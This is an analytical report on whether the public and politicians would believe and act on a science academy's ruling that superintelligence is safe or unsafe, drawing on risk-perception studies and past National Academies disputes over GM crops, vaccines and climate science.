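The 2016 crops report was reassuring, and psychologists who study risk have long argued that people believe reassurance less readily than warnings. If they are right, a science academy could more easily persuade the public that superintelligence is unsafe than that it is safe. Only a "safe" ruling could lift the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, so the ruling with larger consequences would also be harder to believe. But people also tend to doubt warnings of a danger when they dislike the remedy for it.

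### The asymmetry principle

Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. One of his reasons is that bad news usually concerns a definite incident, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is vague. For example, nobody reports that a nuclear plant ran safely for a day.

Slovic and his colleagues gave about a hundred people 45 statements about how managers ran a nuclear power plant, and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in those managers. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) reanalyzed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7 and found that bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and drunk employees lowered trust the most, and a local board with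 the power to close the plant raised it the most.

These people were judging managers by their conduct, not deciding whether to believe a scientific finding. *Better Negative than Positive* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) reports three studies that come closer to the case of an academy's ruling. In the first, people trusted research that found a health risk more than research that found little risk. In the second, people had more confidence in a result the larger the risk it indicated. In the third, people had more confidence in animal tests that found a food additive harmful than in tests that found it harmless.

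The gap in the first study was the same whether or not the source was credible. An academy's good reputation might therefore make either verdict more believable but still leave "safe" harder to believe than "unsafe".

A reasonable person might also trust a finding of harm more than a finding of no harm, because a test can miss an additive's harm if it uses too few animals or too small a dose. White, Pahl and colleagues (2003), in *Trust in Risky Messages*, tried to control for this by varying separately whether a message was alarming and whether it reported a definite finding or a null one. Their 235 participants still trusted alarming messages about food additives more than reassuring ones, but only people who already disliked the additives distrusted the reassuring messages.

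In a second experiment, with 252 participants, White and colleagues added messages about a vitamin, which most people regard as good for them. Participants had more confidence in messages that fitted their existing opinions, and reassuring messages changed their perception of the risk more than alarming ones did. White and colleagues concluded that the earlier result may come from a preference for news that fits existing opinions, since many people already expect the worst of food additives.

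### Does the asymmetry hold up?

Eiser and White describe a similar reversal for trust in managers. They wrote six good and six bad events and told participants that these had happened in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news affected trust more than good news did in the nuclear industry, but good news had the larger effect in pharmaceuticals.

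Other surveys found both effects. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found, as Slovic had, that bad events affected trust more than good ones. In *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues reported two surveys, one on the nuclear industry and one on the food supply. People's reactions depended on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry.

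At least one repeat experiment with a larger sample has also found that people trust a scientist more when he reports harm. In October 2021, 988 Americans saw a slide by a fictional scientist who had reviewed the evidence on BPA, a chemical in many consumer products. On a seven-point scale, those who read that BPA harms people rated his trustworthiness at 5.47 on average, and those who read that it doesn't rated it at 4.48. An earlier run with about 500 people had produced nearly the same gap. But BPA is another substance that people may already suspect, so the gap could come from a preference for bad news as such or from prior opinion. The 2021 sample also had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives.

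Large events can change opinion less than the asymmetry principle implies. Eiser and his colleagues surveyed people who lived about 16 kilometers from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, then surveyed the same people again afterward. Opinion moved only modestly against nuclear power, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones.

Whether people would believe a ruling on superintelligence depends a lot on what they already think of it. If they see it the way they see nuclear power, they would doubt a "safe" ruling, but if they see it the way they see vitamins, they might doubt an "unsafe" one. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait, which suggests that their view of it is closer to their view of nuclear power. However, the institute campaigns for such a delay, and few respondents are likely to have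 thought about the subject for long.

### Different costs of being wrong

Even someone who believes both verdicts equally may act on only one of them. Take a voter who thinks there is an even chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic, and who expects the academy to be right nine times in ten whichever way it rules. An "unsafe" ruling would raise her estimate of the danger to 90%, and a "safe" ruling would lower it to 10%, a shift of 40 points either way. But if she would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, she would still oppose building it after a "safe" ruling. To bring her estimate down to 1%, the academy would have to call a dangerous technology safe less than once in a hundred times.

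Eiser and White tested whether people judge decision makers with these consequences in mind. They borrowed four terms from the study of perception. A "hit" is a correct warning, a "miss" is a danger the manager overlooked, a "false alarm" is a mistaken warning and an "all clear" is a correct reassurance. They described one event of each type at a nuclear plant in two versions, one with managers who were open with the public and one with managers who weren't. Sixty-four people said how each event would change their trust.

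On a scale from −3 to +3, trust rose by an average of 0.37 points after hits and false alarms, and fell after all clears and misses. Eiser and White report the fall as 1.96 points, but their other averages imply about 0.95, so 1.96 is probably a mistake. Correct decisions did not raise trust significantly more than incorrect ones, mainly because of the false alarms. Managers who shut the plant and warned residents, then found that the warning system was faulty, gained more trust than managers who gave an open and correct warning. Trust fell furthest when managers missed a danger and covered it up.

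Eiser and White called these results preliminary and expected people to lose patience with repeated false alarms. Still, the experiment suggests that an academy would risk more by ruling superintelligence safe. If a disaster followed, everyone would know the academy had been wrong. If it instead ruled superintelligence unsafe and governments enforced the prohibition, nobody would build the system that could prove it wrong, so opponents could accuse it of excessive caution but would have no event to cite as evidence.

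A mistaken "safe" ruling could also damage trust in other scientists. In another of their experiments, participants lost some trust in doctors generally when a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe. An academy's members might reasonably worry about this effect, which could make them slow to give a "safe" ruling even when the evidence supported it.

### Opinion after two reassuring reports

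Polls taken before and after real reports are a weaker test than experiments, because other events can also change opinion. But they can show whether an academy's reassurance had any visible effect on the public.

The National Academies' 2016 report on genetically engineered crops seems to have had no effect on whether Americans believed genetically modified food was safe. In August 2014, 57% of Americans told Pew that such food was generally unsafe to eat and 37% said it was safe. The report came out on 17 May 2016, while Pew was conducting a new survey with a different question. In that survey, 39% said genetically modified foods were worse for people's health than other foods. That share was 49% two years later and 51% in October 2019.

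The report probably didn't cause that rise. Few people had heard of it, and Pew found that the increase between 2016 and 2018 came mainly from people who knew little science, who were probably the least likely to read about an academy study. Labels and advertising may have alarmed them, since a shopper could easily take a label as a warning. Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food in July 2016, Congress passed a national labeling law the same month, and food companies were advertising products as free of modified ingredients. Concern might have risen further without the report, but the polls show no sign that it reassured anyone.

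British opinion on shale gas developed differently. In 2011, a company fracking for gas near Blackpool, by pumping fluid underground to crack the rock, caused two small earthquakes. The government's chief scientific adviser asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the risks. Their June 2012 report, *Shale gas extraction in the UK*, concluded that operators could manage the health, safety and environmental risks effectively if they followed best practice and regulators enforced it.

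In early 2012, just over half of people in Britain favored allowing shale gas extraction, according to polls for the University of Nottingham. Support was slightly higher a year after the review, at 58% in July 2013, so there is no evidence that the public rejected its conclusion. By October 2016, however, support had fallen to 37%. The government's survey, which let people say they neither supported nor opposed extraction, found 27% in favor and 21% against in December 2013, and 12% in favor and 40% against in March 2019.

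The timing suggests that something other than disbelief in the review caused the fall. It began after protesters gathered at a drilling site in Balcombe, a Sussex village, in the summer of 2013 and attracted weeks of national news coverage. Many opponents cared about climate change, which the review left out, or about lorries and drilling rigs in the countryside, so they could accept all of its findings and still oppose fracking.

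In August 2019, fracking near Blackpool caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake, and that November the government stopped fracking in England. The earthquake was within the range the reviewers had described, as they had written that such earthquakes would probably be no stronger than about magnitude 3. But people who felt their houses shake had been told that the risks were manageable, and few would have known that figure. Anyone who rules a technology safe has to define "safe", and if the public takes the word to mean that nothing will happen, a minor incident can look like proof that the experts were wrong.

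### How people read a cautious verdict

An academy may also decide that it can't tell. The best example is a series of vaccine safety reviews by the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the National Academies. When its committees had no basis for a conclusion either way, they used one of their standard phrases, that the evidence was "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link.

In 1991 an Institute committee found no evidence either way on whether the whooping cough vaccine of the time caused autism. In 2001 another committee concluded that the evidence favored rejecting a link between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. It found the evidence inadequate on thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury that manufacturers had used in some vaccines. Researchers then published more studies, and in 2004 the committee concluded that the evidence favored rejecting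 both links. The process worked as it should on those two questions, with the committee's conclusions following the evidence as it changed.

A later committee, which reported in 2011, examined 158 possible links, each between one vaccine and one harm, and found the evidence inadequate for 135 of them, or 85%. One was a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The committee found only one study of that link, which it couldn't use because the study lacked an unvaccinated comparison group. It therefore had no reason to suspect a link. But the committee started each question from a neutral position, so it called the evidence inadequate, as it would have if many studies had conflicted.

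On 19 November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines. The new text said that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. In support, the CDC cited the Institute's reviews, which had found the evidence on some infant vaccines inadequate. The committee had used that term to mean that nobody had properly checked.

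The CDC quoted the phrase accurately, and the studies had not excluded every link, but the new page moved the burden of proof. Scientists can't rule out every possible harm from every vaccine, so anyone who treats "not ruled out" as a reason to worry will always have a reason. A committee on superintelligence would face the same problem with more at stake and far less evidence than the vaccine committees had. If it wrote that the evidence was inadequate, campaigners for the prohibition could accurately quote it as an admission that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, and a company could just as accurately quote it as an admission that nobody has shown superintelligence to be dangerous.

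Experts don't always lose trust when they admit uncertainty. *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage* (Wicke, 2025) reports that in studies from other areas of science, telling the public about uncertainty tends to have no effect or a good one, but that studies of COVID-19 often found worse reactions, including less trust in expert guidance. People could react either way to uncertainty about superintelligence. The subject is new to most of them, as many of those other topics were, but a fight over a prohibition would soon make it resemble the pandemic.

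Caution may also turn into alarm as people repeat it. Researchers gave people balanced information to pass from one person to the next. The messages became more negative along the way, especially on topics people dread, and showing people the original text again did not correct this. Most voters would hear of an academy's ruling second-hand, so even a "safe" ruling that listed a few remaining concerns might reach many of them mainly as a list of concerns.

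### Rejecting a danger because of its remedy

Campbell and Kay argued in *Solution Aversion* (2014) that people become skeptical of a problem when they dislike the solution that usually goes with it, which makes warnings harder to believe. This is a type of motivated reasoning in which people defend a view about policy. Someone with no opinion about the atmosphere may doubt that the climate is warming because she expects a call for new taxes to follow.

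In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, followed by a proposed solution. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the proposal was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. The type of proposal made no difference to Democrats' belief.

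Liberals did something similar on crime. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, people who supported gun control played down how often violent break-ins happen. Campbell and Kay therefore see solution aversion as a general habit, not a conservative one.

The samples were small, between 120 and 188 people according to Duke University. If about 30 Republicans read each climate proposal, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 55 points. When other teams recently repeated findings from 164 social science papers published between 2009 and 2018, only about half of the papers held up, and the typical effect was less than half as large as the original. Campbell and Kay published in that period, so the true effect is probably smaller than the one they reported.

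Studies outside the laboratory can't easily confirm it either. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed in climate change were more likely to support a climate policy, and that the connection was stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. As they point out, people's opposition to the policy might be the cause of their doubt about climate change or the result of it. The partisan dispute over climate has also lasted for decades, and many Republicans may now reject the science from habit, without thinking of any particular policy.

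An "unsafe" ruling would keep the Statement's prohibition in force, which is a stronger remedy than a carbon tax. People who distrust government regulation, work in the industry or hope that superintelligence will cure a relative's illness would all have a motive to find fault with the report. A committee could weaken that motive by reporting only on the danger and not mentioning bans, but under the law its finding would still be tied to the prohibition.

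A "safe" ruling can be unwelcome too, because it would allow companies to build superintelligence. People who fear for their jobs or think such machines immoral would have a motive to doubt the finding, though Campbell and Kay didn't test a case like this. Solution aversion therefore works against whichever verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", leads to the policy a person doesn't want.

### Which force is likely to be stronger

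Most people would probably find "safe" harder to believe than "unsafe". Those with no firm opinion would have no preferred policy to defend, so they would be swayed more by the tendency to trust findings of harm and by the much greater harm a mistaken reassurance could do. If the institute's poll is even roughly right, a majority also wants superintelligence to wait. An "unsafe" ruling would confirm their view and lead to the policy they prefer, so solution aversion would add to their doubts about a "safe" one.

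People who strongly oppose regulation or expect great benefits from AI would probably do the reverse, accepting "safe" easily and looking for flaws in "unsafe". They may be a minority, but they could include many of the people who decide what happens, such as investors, company executives and the politicians who listen to them.

The evidence supports the direction of this forecast well but its size poorly. The experiments concern food additives, chemicals, nuclear plants and the climate, and none tested an academy's ruling on a technology that nobody has built. The effect of prior opinion is the most consistent finding, and opinion on superintelligence could change before any academy rules. The results for the pharmaceutical industry suggest that if people came to rely on AI as they rely on medicines, they might believe good news about it more readily than bad.

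## Do politicians act on what academies tell them?

A government can ignore a finding that most voters believe or act on one that few have heard of. The evidence on how American politicians treat scientific advice includes political scientists' counts of how often official documents cite research, and a good record of what presidents and Congress did after they asked the National Academies questions.

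### Which documents cite science

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) has the largest count of scientific papers cited in policy documents. It covers 49,345 reports and hearing records from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning, all from 1995 to 2021. Think tanks are private research groups, many of which supply politicians with arguments and policy ideas. The researchers matched the papers cited in the committee and think tank documents to a database of 122 million scientific publications.

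The share of the documents that cited any scientific paper rose from under 20% in 1995 to more than 35% in 2020. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. The percentage gaps may be smaller than these ratios suggest, because the ratios come from a type of statistical model that usually compares odds. If 25% of Republican committees' documents cited science, odds 1.8 times as high would put the Democratic figure at about 38%.

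Democratic committees cite more science than Republican ones, and a greater interest in heavily researched subjects could explain only part of the difference. Furnas and colleagues followed 80 committees through 13 Congresses and found that when a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it made on average 196 more citations to science over the next two years. Democratic committees also cited more science in 15 of the 17 policy areas.

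The two parties also cite different papers. Of the papers that congressional documents cited at least twice, both parties had cited 31%. Furnas and colleagues shuffled the party labels on the citations to estimate what that share would be if party made no difference, and got 59%. For think tanks, the actual share was 21% and the estimate was 51%. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each published a document on the minimum wage, and only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both. The left-leaning authors had mostly looked for studies of who gains from a higher minimum wage, and the right-leaning authors for studies of lost jobs.

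The kinds of papers that both parties cite are an unpromising sign for a ruling on superintelligence. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that the parties cite the same papers most often on subjects such as public finance and health care costs. In computer science, they shared only 20% to 25% as many papers as would be expected if party made no difference. Papers that both parties cite also tend to be older, and an academy ruling would be new when Congress first had to deal with it.

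### What a citation does and does not show

A citation in a public document doesn't show that a politician read the paper, believed it or voted differently because of it. Much of the congressional material consists of hearing transcripts and witnesses' statements, so the person citing the paper is often a witness, who may have been invited by the minority party or may be citing the paper to attack it. *Social scientists' testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016* notes that politicians use testimony to signal support for ideas as well as to inform their colleagues.

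A lack of citations is hard to interpret too. Republicans might rely on other evidence, such as what businesses tell them, but Furnas and colleagues looked at who testifies at hearings and found no sign that they do. Most American scientists are Democrats, though, and may study the questions that Democratic politicians ask. Republicans would then have fewer useful papers to cite, whatever they thought of scientists, and Furnas and colleagues could not rule this out.

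Politicians may also get their science second-hand. According to *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026), government bodies at every level rely most heavily on think tanks for science-based policy information. A congressional aide might therefore first learn of an academy's ruling from a think tank that already had a position on what Congress should do.

### How far political insiders trust the academies

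Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists, judges and political journalists. They asked about the National Academies by name and about the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a membership society that publishes the journal *Science*.

| Opinion | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
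|---|---|---|
| The National Academies are "very trustworthy" on public policy | 61 | 23 |
| The AAAS is "very trustworthy" on public policy | 41 | 8 |
| Completely trust scientists to create unbiased and accurate knowledge | 44 | 10 |
| Completely or partially trust scientists to do so | 96 | 64 |

The Republican ratings are less negative than they look. "Very trustworthy" was the highest rating, so some of the 77% of Republicans who didn't choose it may have chosen a milder favorable one. About half of each party's insiders trusted scientists partially. Insiders in both parties also trusted scientists more than their own party's voters did, so an academy may find Republican staffers easier to persuade than Republican voters. Two of the study's four funders, Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, are progressive groups, which might make Republicans doubt its findings, but its data and code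 are public.

### A clear answer and an unchanged policy, 2001

George W. Bush settled his climate policy before he asked the National Academies about the science. According to the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001), he told four senators on 13 March that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty under which rich countries would cut their greenhouse gas emissions. He also ruled out mandatory limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His main reasons were economic, but he added that knowledge of the causes of climate change was incomplete.

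On 11 May 2001 two of President George W. Bush's officials wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask which parts of climate science were most and least certain, and requested an answer by early June. The Academies paid for the study themselves and appointed eleven scientists, who met for two days in California. The members included James Hansen of NASA, who had been warning Congress about warming since the 1980s, and Richard Lindzen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a prominent skeptic.

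The National Research Council, the arm of the Academies that ran their studies, published the committee's conclusions as *Climate Change Science* (2001). The committee wrote that greenhouse gases from human activities were accumulating and raising temperatures. It judged recent changes "likely mostly due to human activities", but could not rule out a significant natural contribution.

The White House had also asked whether science had determined a "safe" level of greenhouse gases. The committee replied that it could not answer directly, partly because that would require a value judgment about acceptable risk. A committee on superintelligence might give a similar reply.

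Bush (2001) responded on 11 June in *Remarks on Global Climate Change*, calling the academy "highly respected" and crediting it with finding that people had caused much of the rise in greenhouse gas concentrations. He left out its judgment that people had probably caused most of the warming, and said that "we do not know how much effect natural fluctuations in climate may have had". That statement was accurate, but it did not tell listeners which cause the committee thought more important. He also drew on its answer about safety when he said that nobody could be certain what level of warming was dangerous.

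AIP's *President Bush's Remarks, Report on Climate Change* (2001) shows how easy the omission was to miss. Its summary joined his sentence about rising temperatures to his later one about greenhouse gases, so he seemed to accept that humans had caused the warming.

Bush could accept every finding in the report and consistently oppose Kyoto, because his case against the treaty did not depend on the science. He argued that it exempted China and India, that its targets were arbitrary and that it would cost American jobs. The committee had not assessed any of this, and it made no policy recommendations. Democrats shared some of Bush's objections, since the Senate had voted 95–0 in 1997 against joining a treaty on such terms. Bush promised more money for climate research, which the committee had said was needed.

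Bush's supporters were less careful. The president of Citizens for a Sound Economy, a group that campaigned for less regulation, praised him for pointing out that the academy had found no concrete evidence linking human activity to warming, although the committee had written the opposite in the first sentence of its report.

The report may have changed some minds in Congress. Committee members testified at hearings that summer. Their chairman, Ralph Cicerone, said that some congressional leaders became more convinced of the effect of greenhouse gases, according to the University of Illinois' *Alumnus leads White House-requested climate-change study*. But Cicerone was not a neutral judge of his own report's influence, and Congress passed no limits on emissions.

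In 2003, CBS News' *W. House Guts Global Warming Study* reported that White House editors had cut the academy's conclusion from a draft EPA report on the environment, along with the phrase "likely mostly due to human activities". They also added a study partly paid for by the oil industry. EPA staff protested in a memo, but the agency's head, Christie Todd Whitman, gave way because she feared losing the whole report, and the EPA dropped most of the chapter on global warming. White House officials said the original wording was too definite for a science that was still poorly understood, though two years earlier the same uncertainty had been a reason for more research.

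### Two reviews of one graph, 2006

The next dispute was over the "hockey stick", a graph that the climatologist Michael Mann and his colleagues published in the late 1990s. They estimated past temperatures from tree rings and other natural records. The graph stayed fairly level for centuries and then rose steeply in the twentieth century. They concluded that the 1990s had been the warmest decade in a thousand years and 1998 the warmest year. Two Canadian critics, Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, argued that Mann's statistical method could produce the same shape from random data.

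Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives then asked for reviews. Sherwood Boehlert of the Science Committee asked the National Academies, and Joe Barton of the Energy and Commerce Committee commissioned a panel of three academics led by Edward Wegman, a statistician at George Mason University.

The National Academies reported first, in the National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006). In a press release about the report, *High confidence that planet is warmest in 400 years* (2006), they announced that they were confident in that finding but less confident about temperatures before 1600. The committee considered it plausible that the recent warming was unprecedented in a thousand years, but had less confidence in claims about a single decade or year.

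Wegman's panel reported about three weeks later on a different question. According to Wegman, Scott and Said's *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction*, Barton and a subcommittee chairman wanted independent verification of the critics' case against Mann. The panel backed the critics, but that did not settle whether Mann's conclusion was wrong. A flawed method can still produce a correct result, and other teams had since reached similar conclusions. The Academies had considered that wider evidence.

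People who wanted to dismiss the graph could now cite an official-looking report. On the day Wegman's report came out, the Wall Street Journal editorial *Hockey Stick Hokum* used it to argue that there was no reason to believe Mann, and Barton's committee posted the editorial on its website. Barton's colleagues then held two hearings on the graph. *Followup to the 'Hockeystick' Hearings* (2006), published on RealClimate, a blog Mann co-founded, reported that the scientists who testified were nearly unanimous on the critical points. Furnas and colleagues counted hearings like these among their documents, so a hearing held to cast doubt on Mann's papers could appear in their data as a Republican committee citing science.

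Much of the argument was about procedure. Wegman's panel complained that climate historians relied heavily on statistics but worked in isolation from statisticians. The House Energy and Commerce Committee used this passage in *Subcommittee to Hold Global Warming Hearing*, its announcement of the first hearing. According to Mongabay's *War of words over new climate change report, 'hockey stick' model* (2006), Mann called Wegman's report politicized and objected that it had not been peer reviewed. Wegman's panel said that its members had worked unpaid and had no financial interest in the result.

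Both sides also quoted the Academies' review selectively. RealClimate (2006) quoted their statement that an array of later evidence supported Mann's basic conclusion, and told readers that confidence in it had grown. But the Academies' headline had given equal space to their doubts about the period before 1600.

Scientists used the Academies' review to guide further work. *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (2008) followed its suggestions, used much more data and extended the earlier conclusions. Long after the hearings, a USA Today investigation found plagiarism and inaccuracies in Wegman's report, according to *New Analysis Refutes Barton-Ordered Attack on Climate Science* from the National Wildlife Federation, a campaign group that opposed Barton.

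### Four ways to avoid a finding

Politicians used four methods in these episodes, and all of them could work against a ruling on superintelligence.

| Method | Past example | How it might look with a ruling on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the finding but not the policy | Bush on Kyoto, 2001 | A president agrees that superintelligence is unsafe but says that a ban would let China build it first |
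| Commission a rival panel | Barton and Wegman, 2006 | A committee chairman asks engineers from AI companies for a second opinion |
| Attack the process | Wegman's panel on climate historians, 2006 | A senator points out that several committee members had signed the Statement |
| Cite the report selectively | Citizens for a Sound Economy, 2001 | A lobbyist quotes only the paragraph on uncertainty |

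A politician can often reasonably accept a finding but reject the policy, because scientists have no special authority to weigh a policy's drawbacks. This method also does the least harm to the academy's reputation, because the politician has no need to discredit the scientists.

A rival panel does more damage. Most voters cannot tell a panel of three unpaid academics from an academy committee with outside reviewers, and news reports on "two reviews" make the science look evenly divided. In the experiments on consensus messages, even small signs of dissent weakened the messages' effect. A chairman can also choose the question a panel answers, as Barton did, and get an honest answer that misleads people about the larger issue. The Trump administration also chose its own panel in its 2025 dispute with climate scientists.

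Attacks on the process are the hardest to judge because peer review and conflicts of interest matter and some of the attacks are justified. Selective citation is easier to expose because anyone can compare it with the report, though few people will.

### Democrats and unwelcome advice

Most of these examples involve Republicans, partly because climate is the best-documented dispute and the academies' climate findings have mostly been inconvenient for the party. Democrats have also set aside academy advice that did not suit them.

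In 1992 a Democratic Congress ordered the EPA to base its radiation standard for a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, on the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1995 an academy committee found no scientific basis for limiting the standard to the first 10,000 years, because people's exposure might peak much later. The EPA under Bill Clinton proposed a 10,000-year limit anyway in 1999, and the EPA under George W. Bush adopted it in 2001.

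The reassuring 2016 report on genetically engineered crops is a weaker example. Two months after it came out, Congress passed the national labeling law with votes from both parties, and Barack Obama signed it. Some Democrats voted against the law because they wanted stricter labels. But supporters of labels could accept the academy's finding, since a shopper may want to know how her food was made even if it is safe.

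The academy's advice on Yucca Mountain eventually prevailed. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's 10,000-year limit because the 1992 law had required the agency to base its standard on the academy's findings. The EPA later extended the standard to a million years. Congress could bind an agency to an academy's ruling on superintelligence in the same way.

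## What happened when the US National Academies contradicted the governing party on climate?

In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" gave the agency its legal grounds for limiting those gases under the Clean Air Act. On 29 July 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term, the EPA proposed to rescind it. As Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in a newsletter to members, the proposal relied heavily on a new Energy Department report in which five researchers questioned the prevailing view of climate change. James Comer (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, has since obtained and quoted the newsletter and other internal papers.

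On 7 August the National Academies began their own "fast-track" review. *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence* (Lowry, 2025) announced that a committee would focus on evidence gathered since 2009. Unusually, no federal agency had asked for the review. According to E&E News' *National Academies launches 'fast-track' climate review ahead of EPA rulemaking*, the Academies paid for it with "internal funding" and planned to publish by September, in time to inform the EPA's decision. Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University, led the review.

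The committee reported on 17 September, and the National Academies announced that the evidence of current and future harm was "beyond scientific dispute". The same day, a federal judge rebuked the Energy Department over its rival panel. E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* reported that the panel had worked in secret and without following the transparency law for federal advisory committees. Officials had argued that the law didn't apply because the panel had only reviewed published research. The judge criticized how the panel had worked, which doesn't settle whether its climate claims were right.

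The EPA went ahead with the repeal, and Comer's letter refers to the agency's "final decision". As in 2001, a clear academy finding did not change the policy.

### A chapter for judges

A second publication, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, did the National Academies more harm. The manual helps judges with cases that depend on science. The National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, the education and research body of the federal courts, published the fourth edition on 31 December 2025. It was the first edition with a chapter on climate science, written by Jessica Wentz of Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law and Radley Horton, a climate professor at Columbia.

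Much of the dispute concerned attribution science, which estimates how much more likely human emissions made a particular flood or heat wave. If climate models produce a certain heat wave once in 50 years without those emissions and once in 10 years with them, the emissions made it five times as likely. A city that sues an oil company for its losses must also connect those losses to the company's share of the emissions. Scientists can estimate the share, but a court has to decide how large a share makes a company liable.

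On 29 January 2026 the attorney general of West Virginia and colleagues from other states complained to the Center's director, Judge Robin Rosen, that the chapter was not impartial. On 6 February she told them that the Center had removed it. The National Academies kept it on their own website. On 19 February, 21 attorneys general wrote to McNutt and her elected successor, the biologist Neil Shubin, that the Center had removed the chapter because it was not appropriate for federal judges to use (Montana Department of Justice, 2026).

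McNutt defended the chapter in the Wall Street Journal. She wrote that an oversight committee of judges and scientists had reviewed it, and that a different group had then reviewed it anonymously, according to Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*. The American Geophysical Union, which publishes Eos, and the American Meteorological Society asked the Center to restore it. Some of the manual's other contributors did too, according to Stanford Law School's *Scientists, Engineers and Legal Experts Condemn Partisan Attack on Scientific Reference Manual* (2026). In it, Hank Greely, co-author of the neuroscience chapter, calls the removal "absurd".

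### The threat to federal funds

Republicans then challenged the institution's federal funding. In March another group of attorneys general asked the administration to revoke federal grants to the Center and the National Academies. In a letter published by the Nebraska Attorney General, state attorneys general argued that the chapter's faults broke the law, the terms of grants or the institutions' public commitments. In May House Republicans asked the White House budget director, Russell Vought, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, to investigate whether the government should suspend or debar the Academies. Debarment excludes an organization from new federal contracts and grants, usually for a fixed period, while suspension does so temporarily during an investigation.

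On 15 July the National Academies published a separate report on attributing extreme weather, which a panel had been preparing for more than two years. The panel wrote that attribution science was potentially relevant to several issues in climate lawsuits, including causation and harm. Four days later Trump attacked the Academies on social media over the judges' manual, calling it "fraudulent, biased, and misleading". Inside Climate News' *Trump Lashes Out at National Academies of Sciences Over Climate Guide* noted that he gave no evidence. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that he also wrote that he was ordering officials who control contracts and grants to look at the Academies' funding.

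On 7 August, 19 days after Trump's post, the National Academies took the chapter off their website. National Academies' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review of how the chapter came about, which would examine the Academies' own procedures, "not … the validity of climate science". A spokesperson told Clark that the review should end by the fall, but the National Academy of Sciences' press release on starting it is dated 15 October, ten weeks after the announcement.

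Critics were already dismissing the review. In his letter of 28 August, Comer predicted a "performative whitewashing", demanded documents that the Academies had withheld, and raised the possibility of a subpoena. In late September, House Judiciary Committee staff published an interim report with emails about the chapter's origins.

Officials have apparently made no decision to debar the Academies. The lawyer David Robbins pointed out in Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) that a case gets complicated when a president seems to have announced its outcome. If officials did debar the Academies, they might struggle to persuade a court that they had based the decision on the evidence.

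When its term opened in October, the Supreme Court heard *Suncor v. Boulder*, in which oil companies want to end a climate lawsuit brought by a Colorado city and county. According to Governance & Accountability Institute's *In Court and on the Record* (2026), more than two dozen similar claims may depend on the decision, which is due by June 2027. If the companies win, a judges' guide to climate science will matter much less to the oil companies.

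### What the emails show

Roger Pielke Jr., a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has made the most detailed case against the chapter. In March 2026 he argued that it had a hidden author, Michael Burger. Burger directs the Sabin Center and also works with Sher Edling, the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. Pielke's *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* quotes the emails that the House staff published.

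In December 2022 an adviser at the National Academies invited Burger to write the chapter, suggesting that a 2020 law review article he had co-written contained much of what the chapter needed. Burger accepted, recommended two of his co-authors, Wentz and Horton, to work on it with him, and told the organizers about his lawsuits. On 6 March 2023 Beth Wiggins, the Federal Judicial Center's research director, replied that the committee in charge of the manual appreciated his candor but had decided that he should not be an author. She also warned Wentz and Horton that bias "might inadvertently surface" on legal questions.

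The next day Burger told his two colleagues that he would keep contributing "behind the scenes". In April Wentz sent Horton a draft with Burger's edits, and three days later she told both men that she had changed the legal section in response to their comments. In November she told Wiggins that the chapter drew heavily on earlier work with Burger. According to the House staff, she did not mention that he had commented on the draft.

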